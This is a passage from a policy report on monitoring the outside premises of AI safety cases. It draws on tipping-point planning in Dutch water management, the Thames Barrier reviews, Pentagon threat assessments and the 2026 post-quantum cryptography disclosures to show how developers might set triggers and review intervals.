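| How late they arrive | NIST tests monthly, but other estimates are irregular and often undated | Within a day for some attacks, but weeks or months for many reports |
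| What usually stays private | Failed suppliers' names and the most realistic test results | Silent fixes and when each organisation installs its patches |
| How people could game them | Do well on announced tests but check real orders carelessly | Close reports without fixing the flaw, or split one flaw into several records |

Software produces far more data than DNA screening, but the data isn't always better evidence, because some of it comes from security companies that earn money from customers who worry about attacks. In the OpenEMR case, VulnCheck published many of the flaws, ran the decoys that detected the attacks and sells a service that covers such flaws. Its observations can still be accurate, but an owner should look for a second source before changing a major conclusion.

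AI can also distort the counts. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written attack code now often appears online after a prominent flaw becomes public. VulnCheck's staff rejected many other supposed attack programs because they contained no attack code. A developer that counted these files without testing them would mistake an increase in published text for an increase in attackers' capability.

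The bigger problem in DNA screening is that the most useful information may also be the most dangerous to publish. Naming the suppliers that failed a test would help attackers as well as the developer trying to judge its premise. As with a feed of misuse cases, the public could get a single failure rate, while governments and the suppliers concerned get the details.

### A minimum set of defender indicators

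A developer whose safety case depends on these defences would need at least the following:

- The share of DNA suppliers that screen both orders and customers, counted by supplier and by order, including suppliers outside voluntary schemes.
- The share of realistic, unannounced test orders that suppliers stop, with the number of orders and how the testers chose the suppliers.
- The number of software flaws that attackers newly exploit each month, from one source with a fixed definition.
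- The share of those flaws that attackers use within a day, a week and a month of disclosure.
- The time makers take to release fixes and the time users take to install them, measured separately.
- The number of confirmed flaws awaiting a fix, by severity and by how long they have waited.

Every figure needs a date, a denominator and the name of whoever collected it. The developer should also look at figures for the organisations its safety case is about, since a national average could improve while hospitals fell behind. Similarly, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that security teams cannot set priorities from severity scores alone and must also know which of their systems are exposed and how much harm a failure would cause.

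Installation times are probably the largest gap in this set. A developer could start to fill it by asking the same 50 hospitals every quarter how long they took to install ten urgent patches, and having an auditor check a few of the answers. Hospitals that agree to take part may be better run than most, so they would probably install patches faster than the sector as a whole. But if even these hospitals took three weeks, the developer would have good reason to drop a premise that hospitals patch within one week.

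## Setting the signal that triggers a reassessment

A developer that measures how quickly hospitals install patches still has to decide at what figure it should act. If its safety case needs hospitals to patch within seven days, a trigger set at seven days would come too late, because the developer needs time to notice the change and strengthen its safeguards. Water managers have dealt with this problem for longer than AI developers. They have to decide decades in advance when to raise a dike or replace a flood barrier, without knowing how fast the sea will rise.

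### Adaptation tipping points

In *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010) started with the ways the Netherlands already prevented floods, supplied drinking water and protected Rotterdam's harbour. For each one, they looked for the adaptation tipping point, the amount of change at which the current policy can no longer meet its objectives. They then used climate scenarios to estimate when that much change might occur, whereas studies of climate change usually start with the scenarios and work out the consequences.

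A new forecast changes only the expected date of a tipping point, so planners do not have to start again. Looking for tipping points first can also change their priorities. Kwadijk and colleagues found that climate change and sea level rise were more likely to threaten the fresh water supply in the west of the country than to cause flooding there.

An AI developer can ask the same question about a safeguard. Suppose a developer gives hospitals' security teams and other defenders access to each new hacking model on the day it launches. They use it to find flaws in their software, which take three months to fix. This plan works as long as open-weight models of the same ability arrive at least three months later, so its tipping point is a lag of three months. If the lag is now eight months and shrinks by half a month every month, it will reach three months in ten months' time. If it shrinks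 twice as fast, that will take only five. (These numbers, like those in the later examples, are invented.)

A tipping point is only as definite as the objective that defines it. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) estimated that the Dutch plan to supply fresh water from the IJsselmeer, a large lake, would last about 30 years. Later model runs suggested that this estimate fit a strict standard of one water shortage in 100 years. If the country accepted one shortage in 10 years, the same plan could last about 50 years.

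*Technical Policy Briefing Notes* describes changing the objective as an often overlooked way to adapt. This can be reasonable for a water supply, but it is risky for a safety case. A developer that raises its limit on acceptable risk whenever a safeguard is about to fall short of that limit will never reach a tipping point. Any change to the objective should therefore be a separate decision, with its own recorded reasons.

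### Mapping the alternatives

Once planners know roughly when a policy will fail, they need to know what could replace it. Haasnoot and colleagues combined tipping points with ideas from assumption-based planning, including its signposts, in a method they call dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners list the available actions and estimate how long each would keep working, called its "sell-by date". They then draw a map like a metro map, where each line is an action that ends at its tipping point and the stations show where planners can switch to another action. The dates need to be only roughly right, for example about 50 years, with a range of 40 to 60.

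Raising the IJsselmeer's water level by 10 centimetres in spring would work until 2050 to 2060 without new infrastructure. Raising it by 60 centimetres would work until 2070 to 2090, and raising it by 1.1 metres would last beyond 2100. The largest rise is expensive, and the Netherlands would not need it before about 2080. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore suggested using water more efficiently at first, while adopting planning rules that kept open the option of raising the lake much higher.

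The developer with the hacking model could make a similar map. The table assumes that the lag is eight months today.

| Plan | Fails when the lag falls below | Sell-by date if the lag shrinks by half a month per month | Sell-by date if it shrinks by a month per month | Time to put in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give defenders access at launch (current plan) | 3 months | Month 10 | Month 5 | None |
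| Also pay for more people to fix flaws | 2 months | Month 12 | Month 6 | 2 months |
| Give defenders access two months before launch | 1 month | Month 14 | Month 7 | 4 months |

Paying for more people gains only one or two months, though it looks like the easy next step. Early access takes longer to arrange but lasts longer, so the developer might do better to go straight to it. The table also shows that none of these plans would last much more than a year, so the developer would need to look for one that does not depend on the lag.

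The evidence for the method is limited. Haasnoot and colleagues intended their Dutch case as an illustration, made many simplifying assumptions, and relied on expert judgement and earlier studies for the sell-by dates. Dutch policymakers liked the approach, but that does not show it leads to better decisions.

### What the Thames reviews found

London has used an adaptive plan of this kind since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, closes to keep out dangerously high tides. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, wrote the Thames Estuary 2100 plan to decide when to raise the river walls and when to replace or upgrade the barrier. According to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021), the plan's ten-year monitoring review covered ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, and the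 people and property in the floodplain.

The table combines dates from *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) and the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to protect London later in the century | 2050 | 2040 |
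| Have the chosen option in place | 2070 | 2070 |

The sea had risen at about the rate the planners expected, so sea level alone gave no reason to change the dates. The upstream deadline moved because the barrier was closing more often. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that if the barrier closes too often, staff cannot maintain it to the required standard and it may become less reliable. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the barrier open during more high tides.

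The safeguard's own limits therefore mattered sooner than the outside change the plan was about. A developer could have the same problem if more people tried to misuse its model. Its filters might catch the same share of attempts, but the staff who review the alerts could run out of time. The developer should measure their workload as well as the number of attempts.

The review also lengthened the time allowed between choosing an option and having it in place, from 20 years in the 2012 plan to 30 in the revised plan. e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood* quotes a critic, Cloke, who notes that the original barrier took 31 years to build after the flood of 1953 and objects to a "wait-and-see attitude". Those 31 years include the time spent deciding what to build, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that 20 years was optimistic. The agency replies that it plans for a range of climates and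 that a decision by 2040 leaves enough time.

### Calculating the trigger

Haasnoot and colleagues point out that most actions take time to put in place, so planners have to start before the tipping point. How long before depends on how far the indicator will move in the meantime. If it worsens at a steady rate, then

distance from the tipping point = rate of change × (detection delay + response time) + error margin

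The detection delay is the time between the indicator reaching the trigger and someone noticing. The response time runs from that point until the new safeguard works. The margin covers measurement errors.

In the hacking example, the tipping point is a lag of 3 months, and the lag shrinks by 0.5 months per month. Detection takes 1 month, arranging early access for defenders takes 4 months, and the margin is 1 month of lag. The developer should therefore set the trigger 0.5 × (1 + 4) + 1 = 3.5 months above the tipping point, at a lag of 6.5 months.

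The lag is 8 months today and falls to 6.5 months in month 3. The developer notices in month 4, when the lag is 6 months, and has early access ready in month 8, when it is 4 months. That leaves a margin of one month of lag, or two calendar months, before the old plan would have failed. If the developer had waited for a lag of 3 months before acting, the plan would have been inadequate for five months.

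The trigger is sensitive to the inputs:

| Situation | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 6.5 months |
| The lag shrinks by a month per month | 9 months |
| The developer measures the lag every three months and takes another month to analyse it | 8 months |
| Contracts for early access are ready, so the response takes one month | 5 months |

In the second row, the trigger is above the current lag of eight months, so the developer would have to start at once. In the third, infrequent measurement uses up all the time the developer had. The last row is the most useful, because a developer usually has more control over its own response time than over the outside world. If the developer prepares a response in advance, it can wait longer before deciding whether the response is necessary.

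The developer should use the fastest plausible rate, since the margin is meant to cover measurement errors and may not be large enough to also cover a wrong forecast. It should also compare the trigger with recent data before adopting the plan. In 2026, AISI and Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, so this developer might well have passed its trigger before the plan started.

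### Sudden jumps

The formula fails when the indicator moves too fast for the developer to respond in time. Suppose the lag is eight months and a new open-weight model then cuts it to two. The lag passes the trigger and the tipping point on the same day. The developer needs a month to notice and four to respond, so its plan is inadequate for five months no matter where it set the trigger.

The developer could try to allow for such jumps by adding six months to the margin. The trigger would then be a lag of 12.5 months, which is longer than the current lag, so the alarm would always be on. This would show that the developer should not depend on this premise, but finding out this way would take a lot of effort.

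A better approach is to estimate how much harm would build up before a response took effect. If the plan's failure caused £1 million of expected harm per month and the developer's limit was £3 million, detection and response together could take no more than three months. A five-month delay would be unacceptable even if a jump seemed unlikely. Clymer and colleagues apply a version of this test when they simulate a jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard.

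Some jumps also come with a little warning. Moonshot AI offered its recent models on its own servers 11 or 12 days before it planned to publish the weights. A developer could treat the launch of the hosted version as the trigger, without waiting for the lag to be measured. The developer would then have enough time to switch on a restriction it had already tested, but far too little to design one.

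### False alarms and misses

A trigger can go off when the premise is still true, or fail to go off when it is false. The trigger for the DNA screening premise in the worked register can do both. The premise requires suppliers to stop at least 95% of dangerous orders, and the trigger is fewer than 95 stopped orders in a quarterly test of 100. Chance alone can put the test result on the wrong side of that threshold. The trigger also leaves no time to respond, because it is set at the level where the premise becomes false.

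The table shows how often it would mislead the premise's owner. The premise is true in the first case, where suppliers actually stop 97% of dangerous orders, and false in the second, where they stop only 93%.

| Trigger | False alarms per test if the true rate is 97% | Misses per test if the true rate is 93% |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 95 of 100 stopped | 8% | 29% |
| Fewer than 97 of 100 stopped | 35% | 7% |
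| Fewer than 380 of 400 stopped | About 1% | About 7% |

Raising the trigger from 95 to 97 catches more real failures, but it would produce a false alarm in about one of every three quarters. Owners who receive that many might stop taking them seriously. A larger test reduces both kinds of error, but the last trigger is still at 95%, which leaves no time to respond. To get an earlier warning without frequent false alarms, the developer would need an even larger test or a safety case that works with less reliable screening.

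Water managers face the same difficulty. Haasnoot and colleagues note that a trend in peak river flows is very hard to detect because the flows vary so much from year to year, whereas sea level and land use change gradually and are easier to follow. A trend in the number of rare, severe attacks is similarly hard to detect. The share of test orders stopped is easier to use because the developer can make the test larger.

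A developer can also reduce errors by using several indicators. Suppose it has three, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 30% chance of missing a real failure, and the errors are independent.

| Rule for acting | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator reaches its trigger | 27% | 3% |
| At least two do | 3% | 22% |
| All three do | 0.1% | 66% |

Requiring a signal from two of three indicators before reassessing leads to fewer false alarms and fewer missed changes than relying on one indicator. The gain is smaller if the indicators share a weakness, as three benchmarks would if the answers to all of them were in a model's training data. A developer tracking open-weight models could combine a private hacking test, reports of attackers using these models, and the time defenders take to notice an attack, since errors in these indicators would probably have different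 causes.

### Look, reassess, restrict

How much evidence a developer needs depends on how much the response costs. If C is the cost of a response, H is the harm it would prevent if the premise were false, and p is the chance that the premise is false, the response is worthwhile when

p × H > C

Suppose a timely response would prevent £20 million of harm if a premise has failed. A reassessment that costs £200,000, including fixes, is worthwhile if the chance that the premise has failed is more than 1%. A restriction that costs £2 million in lost business and inconvenience is worthwhile only if that chance is more than 10%, so it makes little sense to give both the same trigger.

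For the hacking model, the developer could set three triggers with the same formula:

| Response | Trigger | What happens | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 7.5 months | Repeat the measurement and check it against other tests | 2 months |
| Reassess | 6.5 months | Revise the safety case and arrange early access for defenders | 4 months |
| Restrict | 5 months | Limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted defenders | 1 month |

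The first trigger is higher because the investigation has to finish before the reassessment begins. If the lag shrinks steadily from eight months, the developer notices the first trigger in month 2 and has the investigation's results in month 4, when it notices the second trigger. It notices the third in month 7, one month before early access for defenders is due. The developer then still has time to impose the restriction by month 8 if the work on early access is late, and may not need the restriction if that work is on schedule.

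The responses also have side effects. Restricting access to a hacking model can keep hospitals as well as criminals from using it, and closing the Thames Barrier too often can make it less reliable. An expert in *Before the flood* says that reducing forecasting errors could help extend the barrier's life, presumably by preventing unnecessary closures.

### The dispute over tripwires

People disagree about how much should happen automatically when an indicator reaches its trigger. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI might be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" for automatic strategic responses. AI systems have already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to stay difficult for years, yet no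 single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance. People also dispute what a threshold means once AI has crossed it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could fully anticipate.

MMLU, one of their examples, shows how a sensible threshold can lose its meaning. It tests knowledge in 57 subjects. When the test came out in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%, so 90% might have seemed a natural trigger. GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s. A difference of a few points around the trigger would now be weak evidence of what a model can do, and a developer could raise its model's score by training for the test.

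However, Sarma and colleagues also recommend "explicit triggers for reassessment" with observable indicators. For example, they say planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. So they object to committing in advance to a particular response, but accept that some events should force a reassessment.

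The case for binding triggers is that the people who decide how to respond will often have a product to launch. If they can reinterpret the threshold when it is reached, they can usually find a reason to continue. A rule they accepted earlier, when less was at stake, makes that harder. The milestones that Sarma and colleagues cite are only weak evidence against such rules, because in most cases nobody had promised to act when AI reached them.

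OpenAI's threshold for hacking is a better test of whether a preset threshold leads to a restriction. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September the company said its Astra model had reached the Critical level, and that it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers while releasing the rest of the model broadly. But OpenAI might have imposed the restriction without the threshold, because it was also preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to reassure governments. A company can also drop a commitment before it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable.

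A reasonable compromise is to make the reassessment compulsory and attach a default response to it. In the hacking example, the premise's owner would have to begin the reassessment within two days of noticing that the lag had fallen to the second trigger. If nobody had reached a decision by the time the lag fell to the third trigger, the restriction would take effect automatically. Someone outside the product team could cancel it, but only with written reasons. This lets people respond to circumstances nobody foresaw when writing the rule, while preventing indecision from leaving an outdated safeguard in place.

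### Why AI is harder to track than sea level

The water managers' order of questions suits AI safety cases, but their timetables are too long. The Thames plan allows 30 years between a decision and a finished defence. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some of these companies sell security products, so they may benefit from urgency. Still, open-weight models have trailed the frontier by months, which leaves little time for a response that takes a year.

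AI also tends to change in steps, because developers release models on particular days. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and its successor succeeded in every completed run, so the success rate showed no gradual rise from which to calculate a trigger. An indicator that gives partial credit, such as the number of steps completed, is more likely to move before such a jump. Sea level may not always change smoothly either. *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea level rise* argues that rapid acceleration will remain possible in the coming decades, and recommends investigating early warning systems.

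The largest difference is that attackers and developers, unlike the sea, react to the indicators. Criminals who learn that a developer watches one forum for jailbreaks can sell them on another. A rival that knows which test score would bring new restrictions could train its model to score just below it. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public leaderboard, where it could make a better impression than the released version. A developer could also have a reason to make its model look weaker. Developers should therefore keep some tests private, change them regularly and include a few unannounced checks.

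### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

A safety case may assume that thieves cannot read a model's parameters while the developer sends them between data centres. This assumption depends on the cryptography that protects the connection. Experts have long expected quantum computers to eventually break some widely used methods, so organisations have been planning to move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. Many had planned to take several years to make the move.

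On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not identify the affected methods, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

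The companies had told the US government before they told the public. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their migration immediately. Eight large technology companies supported faster migration the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) but did not set a shared deadline.

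Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own migrations in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. They had expected to take several more years. They also restricted access to the findings and began strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The other dates in the news that week had been set earlier. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that an existing rule requires new national security systems to use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, and that Google had already chosen 2029 for its own switch. Reports differ on an executive order from earlier in 2026. Otto says it moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, while Matishak and Martin say that agencies still have until 2035 overall but must protect their most important systems by 2030 or 2031,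 depending on the use. A register owner who needs the date should check the order itself.

Nobody has shown that the weaknesses allow a practical attack, so the companies acted before the tipping point. Acting early makes sense because migration is slow and the NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If a file must stay secret for five years and migration takes half a year, its owner has to start at least five and a half years before anyone can break the old method. The trigger therefore has to allow for the secrecy period as well as the migration time.

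An earlier signal had come in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so restricting anything would have been premature. But a developer with a graded plan could have treated the news as a trigger and spent the next four months listing where its safety case depended on cryptography.

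The public warnings were hard to act on. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Part of the confusion came from a separate Anthropic paper, published days before the NSA's advice, that described a theoretical advance against the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in those standards over the long run. Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the government was referring to this paper. Anthropic and OpenAI made clear three days later that the new weaknesses were unrelated to it.

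During those three days, a register owner could have concluded that the new standards were failing and paused the migration, the opposite of what the government wanted. A warning should therefore identify the premise in doubt, here the security of some older methods, even when its technical details must stay secret.

The companies are also withholding their exact discovery timelines, so other developers cannot calculate how long they relied on the old premise after someone had found it doubtful, but they can shorten their own response time. The NSA advised organisations to inventory the public-key methods they use, and suggested that larger versions of existing methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, might serve as a stopgap where an upgrade is not yet possible. A developer could begin with the connections that carry model parameters, since thieves who record that traffic today might still find it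 valuable once they can decrypt it.

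## Scheduled reviews: the example of threat assessments in defence acquisition

A trigger works only if someone chose a suitable indicator and is still measuring it. Scheduled reviews can catch changes that triggers miss, because people re-examine every premise on a set date whether or not anything seems to have changed. The US Department of Defense uses both when it develops weapons, and has published much of the procedure.

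A weapon has to work against the enemy forces that exist when it enters service, but engineers design it many years earlier. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the average time to deliver a new capability at over 12 years. The true average may be longer because some delayed programmes had not yet set new delivery dates.

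*DOD Instruction 5000.86, Acquisition Intelligence* (2020) tells programmes to plan for the threat expected at least ten years after a weapon is first ready for use. A programme that took 12 years would therefore need to start with an estimate of what enemies will have at least 22 years later. Any such estimate will be partly wrong, so the Department of Defense has to keep revising it during development.

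### The lifecycle threat report

The main document for this is the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report, which assesses the threats to a weapon. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019), a VOLT report covers an adversary's strategy and tactics, its current and future forces, the performance of its weapons, and trends in technology. Much of the content comes from a shared library of 300 modules on topics such as air-to-air missiles and electronic warfare. The modules cover the next 20 years, two years less than the 12-year programme would need at the start.

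The Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021) describes how people produce a VOLT. A Threat Steering Group meets first, with members from the programme office, the intelligence agencies and the testers. The group identifies what the weapon must be able to do, which of its parts are critical and which threats matter. An intelligence centre then writes the report, explaining how each relevant module affects this particular weapon.

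The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) validates the reports for the biggest programmes. According to AcqNotes' *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT)*, the military service or agency responsible for the weapon validates the rest. DIA checks that a report is complete, uses accepted methods and agrees with the evidence and existing intelligence positions. The last check should catch careless claims, but it could also make it harder for an analyst to include an unusual but correct view.

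Major programmes need official approval at Milestone A to develop the technology, at Milestone B to develop the weapon and at Milestone C to start production. Most of the intelligence they use is due before Milestone A, with updates before B and C. Major programmes must generally have a VOLT at several points, including production decisions and operational testing. The official who decides whether a programme may continue can waive this requirement, but the Pentagon's testing director must also agree if the director's office oversees the programme. Between these decisions, department policy requires the intelligence centres to update the modules every two years.

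### Why the department replaced its old reports

Before the VOLT, programmes relied on the System Threat Assessment Report. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2016) found that these reports often ran to several hundred pages and took up to nine months to produce. They tended to arrive after officials had approved a weapon's requirements and engineers had begun to design it. Officials told GAO that programme managers used the reports mainly to meet a requirement before the next milestone. DIA estimated that as much as 80% of the material was repetitive and not specific to any programme.

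The module library was meant to fix this. When an analyst updates the module on fighter aircraft, every programme that uses it gets the new information at once. In a pilot, DIA produced a VOLT for a surveillance aircraft in three months, but this is weak evidence because it was a single pilot by the agency that designed the system. By 2019 the intelligence centres were finding that modules took longer to create than they had expected. Some Army and Navy officials did not know that the modules would change over time. They thought the VOLT would be the old report moved online, and Army officials worried that it would contain less detail about each weapon.

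### Critical intelligence parameters

A review every two years would be too slow to catch a sudden advance in an adversary's weapons. Programme managers therefore also set critical intelligence parameters, which are foreign capabilities that would seriously undermine the programme's own weapon if an adversary reached them. Intelligence centres monitor these parameters and report on them.

Suppose an aircraft due to enter service in 12 years has to fire its missiles from 80 kilometres away without an enemy fighter's radar tracking it. (The details are invented because the department keeps its own examples on a classified network.) The parameter would be a foreign fighter radar that can track this aircraft at 80 kilometres. If the best such radar can track the aircraft at 50 kilometres today, and that range grows by 3 kilometres a year, it will reach 80 in year 10, two years before the aircraft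 enters service.

If better protection takes four years to design and fit, work has to start by year 8, when the radar's range is 74 kilometres. A manager who waited until year 10 would have to deliver the aircraft two years late or with a known weakness. The Department of Defense instruction requires the armed services to oversee this kind of comparison so that programmes plan and fund upgrades before an adversary reaches the parameter. In water management terms, the parameter is the tipping point, and the trigger for action has to come earlier.

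### What happens after a breach

A breach occurs when an adversary's capability passes the parameter. GAO and the 2020 instruction describe what should happen next:

1. Analysts at a military intelligence centre decide that a breach has occurred and that it will affect the programme.
2. The centre notifies the relevant offices in the department.
3. A joint review works out which of the weapon's requirements depended on the old level of threat.
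4. The programme manager convenes the Configuration Steering Board, which oversees changes to the weapon's requirements and design, to consider how to reduce the problem.
5. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, has the breach reviewed if necessary and recommends a response to the officials who set the requirements.

The result might be a change to the requirements, a series of upgrades or a new programme. The instruction does not prescribe which, and it sets no deadline for the board to meet. A breach forces a reassessment, but a slow programme could still leave the weakness in place for years.

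The programme manager sets the parameter, but somebody outside the programme decides whether an adversary has reached it. This is the procedure's most useful feature, because it gives a manager under pressure to deliver less opportunity to explain the problem away. In the worked register for the hosted AI model, the developer's own staff do both jobs.

There seems to be no detailed public account of a breach, so outsiders cannot tell how often breaches happen, how quickly programmes respond or whether the weapons improve as a result.

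### Late assessments in missile defence

The closest documented case concerns threat assessments that arrived late. The Missile Defense Agency (MDA) develops systems that shoot down ballistic missiles. Tests of such missiles rose from about 70 in 2005 to nearly 180 in 2016, so the agency needed more assessments, but the intelligence centres that write them did not receive more staff.

In 2016 and 2017, MDA asked for new assessments of six countries to replace versions from 2014 to 2016, but it did not expect to have them until 2019. Meanwhile, it used the old versions to make design decisions for some of its systems. GAO warned that these systems could have capability gaps. The public version of its report omits the names of the systems and does not show that any such gap appeared.

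MDA had also asked for new modules every year instead of every two years, which two intelligence centres said was unrealistic with their current staff. Part of the delay came from how MDA made its requests. It ranked country assessments and individual missile assessments on separate lists, although many of the same experts worked on both. The centres answered requests in the order they arrived, so an urgent request could wait behind a minor one. MDA also preferred to ask for as much detail as possible because it did not yet know what it would need, and an assessment of one missile could take a year or more.

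MDA had more freedom than most weapons programmes, and used it to leave intelligence analysts out of some decisions about which threats to design against, which it considered its own decisions. DIA also could not validate the computer models of enemy missiles that MDA used to test its systems, so errors or bias in the models could have gone unnoticed.

GAO has since reported that MDA and the intelligence centres now meet every quarter to agree on priorities, and intelligence officials said these meetings had significantly improved coordination. In May 2022, MDA and the centres also agreed to develop threat models together. In September 2024, almost five years after GAO's public report, a senior Pentagon official required MDA to give the intelligence agencies information so that they could monitor threats relevant to its Next Generation Interceptor. These changes are encouraging, but GAO's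 update does not show whether assessments now arrive in time for design decisions.

### The timetable for Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If reports come six months apart, the latest one could be about seven months out of date by the time the next one appears. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones in hacking by as little as four months, so an open-weight model could catch up with a model that was new in the last report before the next report comes out.

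Anthropic must also publish an analysis outside this schedule in two situations:

- It publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are those from chemical and biological weapons, seriously misaligned AI and automated research.
- It determines that a model it uses internally could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish.

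Both conditions concern Anthropic's own models, so neither would require an update if another company released an open-weight model that gave novices as much help with biological weapons as Claude would without its safeguards. Anthropic could still choose to publish one. Its next Risk Report would have to discuss any other factors material to the risk analysis, but that report might be almost six months away.

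Other developers' timetables have had a similar focus. OpenAI's April 2025 framework ties assessments mainly to new models and to significant changes in how the company deploys existing ones. Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements but does not oblige it to reassess its existing models.

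The table compares the defence procedure with Anthropic's, leaving aside any updates that the law requires.

| | US weapons programmes | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Regular schedule | New threat modules every two years | Risk Report every three to six months |
| Before or at a major decision | Updated intelligence before milestones | Analysis when it releases a much more capable model |
| After an outside event | Review when an adversary reaches a set parameter | No listed requirement |
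| Who checks the assessment | DIA, or the military service or agency responsible | Outside reviewers in some cases |

The two checks in the last row differ in how often they happen. Validation is a normal part of producing a VOLT, but Anthropic has to complete a full external review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review, but describes the practice as an experiment.

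### What AI developers could copy

The simplest addition would be a third reason for an off-cycle analysis. For the worked register, the developer could promise to publish one within 30 days if an open-weight model scored 55 on the biology test, or if DNA suppliers stopped fewer than 95 of 100 test orders. These are already the register's triggers, so the developer would only add a public duty to respond. Like the Pentagon, it could keep the details of a trigger confidential if publishing them would help attackers, but an outsider would then need a copy to check that the developer kept its promise.

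Someone independent should also decide whether a premise has failed. Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers would be a reasonable start. Under these rules, a reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in the company, its reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there, and they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. Independent reviewers would still need access to evidence from outside the developer, such as separate tests or misuse data, just as DIA can compare a threat report with other intelligence.

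Developers could also describe the outside world in shared modules. One module might cover the hacking ability of open-weight models and another the state of DNA screening. Each developer would then write only about how those facts affect its own safety case. This would avoid much of the repetition that DIA found in the old threat reports, though an error in a shared module would spread to every safety case that used it.

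Other parts of the defence system would be hard for AI companies to copy. Intelligence agencies can collect secret information about foreign weapons using methods that would be illegal for a private company. AI companies can see some misuse directly, but mostly on their own services. The people they need to watch are also less predictable than a foreign air force, which must build and test a new missile before relying on it.

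Weapons programmes move slowly enough for an update every two years to be useful, while an AI safety case might hold for only a few months. The Pentagon also buys the weapons it reviews. It can refuse to fund the next stage, and its own forces suffer if a weapon fails, so it has good reason to want bad news early. An AI developer has many customers, but most of the people a misused model could harm are not among them. Copying the paperwork without giving anyone the power to delay a release would omit much of what could make the defence system work.

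### Choosing a review interval

Reviews can be too frequent as well as too rare. Anthropic's original policy called for a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of updates that a round in 2024 finished three days late, and that the company thought the extra time had improved the results. It then extended the interval to six months because teams had been prioritising frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. A company that relaxes a deadline after missing it deserves some suspicion, but the explanation is plausible. The Pentagon's intelligence centres had the same difficulty when MDA asked them for annual updates.

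A rough calculation can help to set the interval between reviews. Suppose, using invented figures, that a review costs £50,000, the safety case's external premises fail 0.4 times a year, and each month a failure goes unnoticed causes £100,000 of expected harm. If only reviews detect failures, and failures are equally likely at any time, each will go unnoticed for half the interval on average.

| Time between reviews | Yearly cost of reviews | Yearly harm from unnoticed failures | Total |
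|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | £600,000 | £20,000 | £620,000 |
| 3 months | £200,000 | £60,000 | £260,000 |
| 6 months | £100,000 | £120,000 | £220,000 |
| 12 months | £50,000 | £240,000 | £290,000 |
| 24 months | £25,000 | £480,000 | £505,000 |

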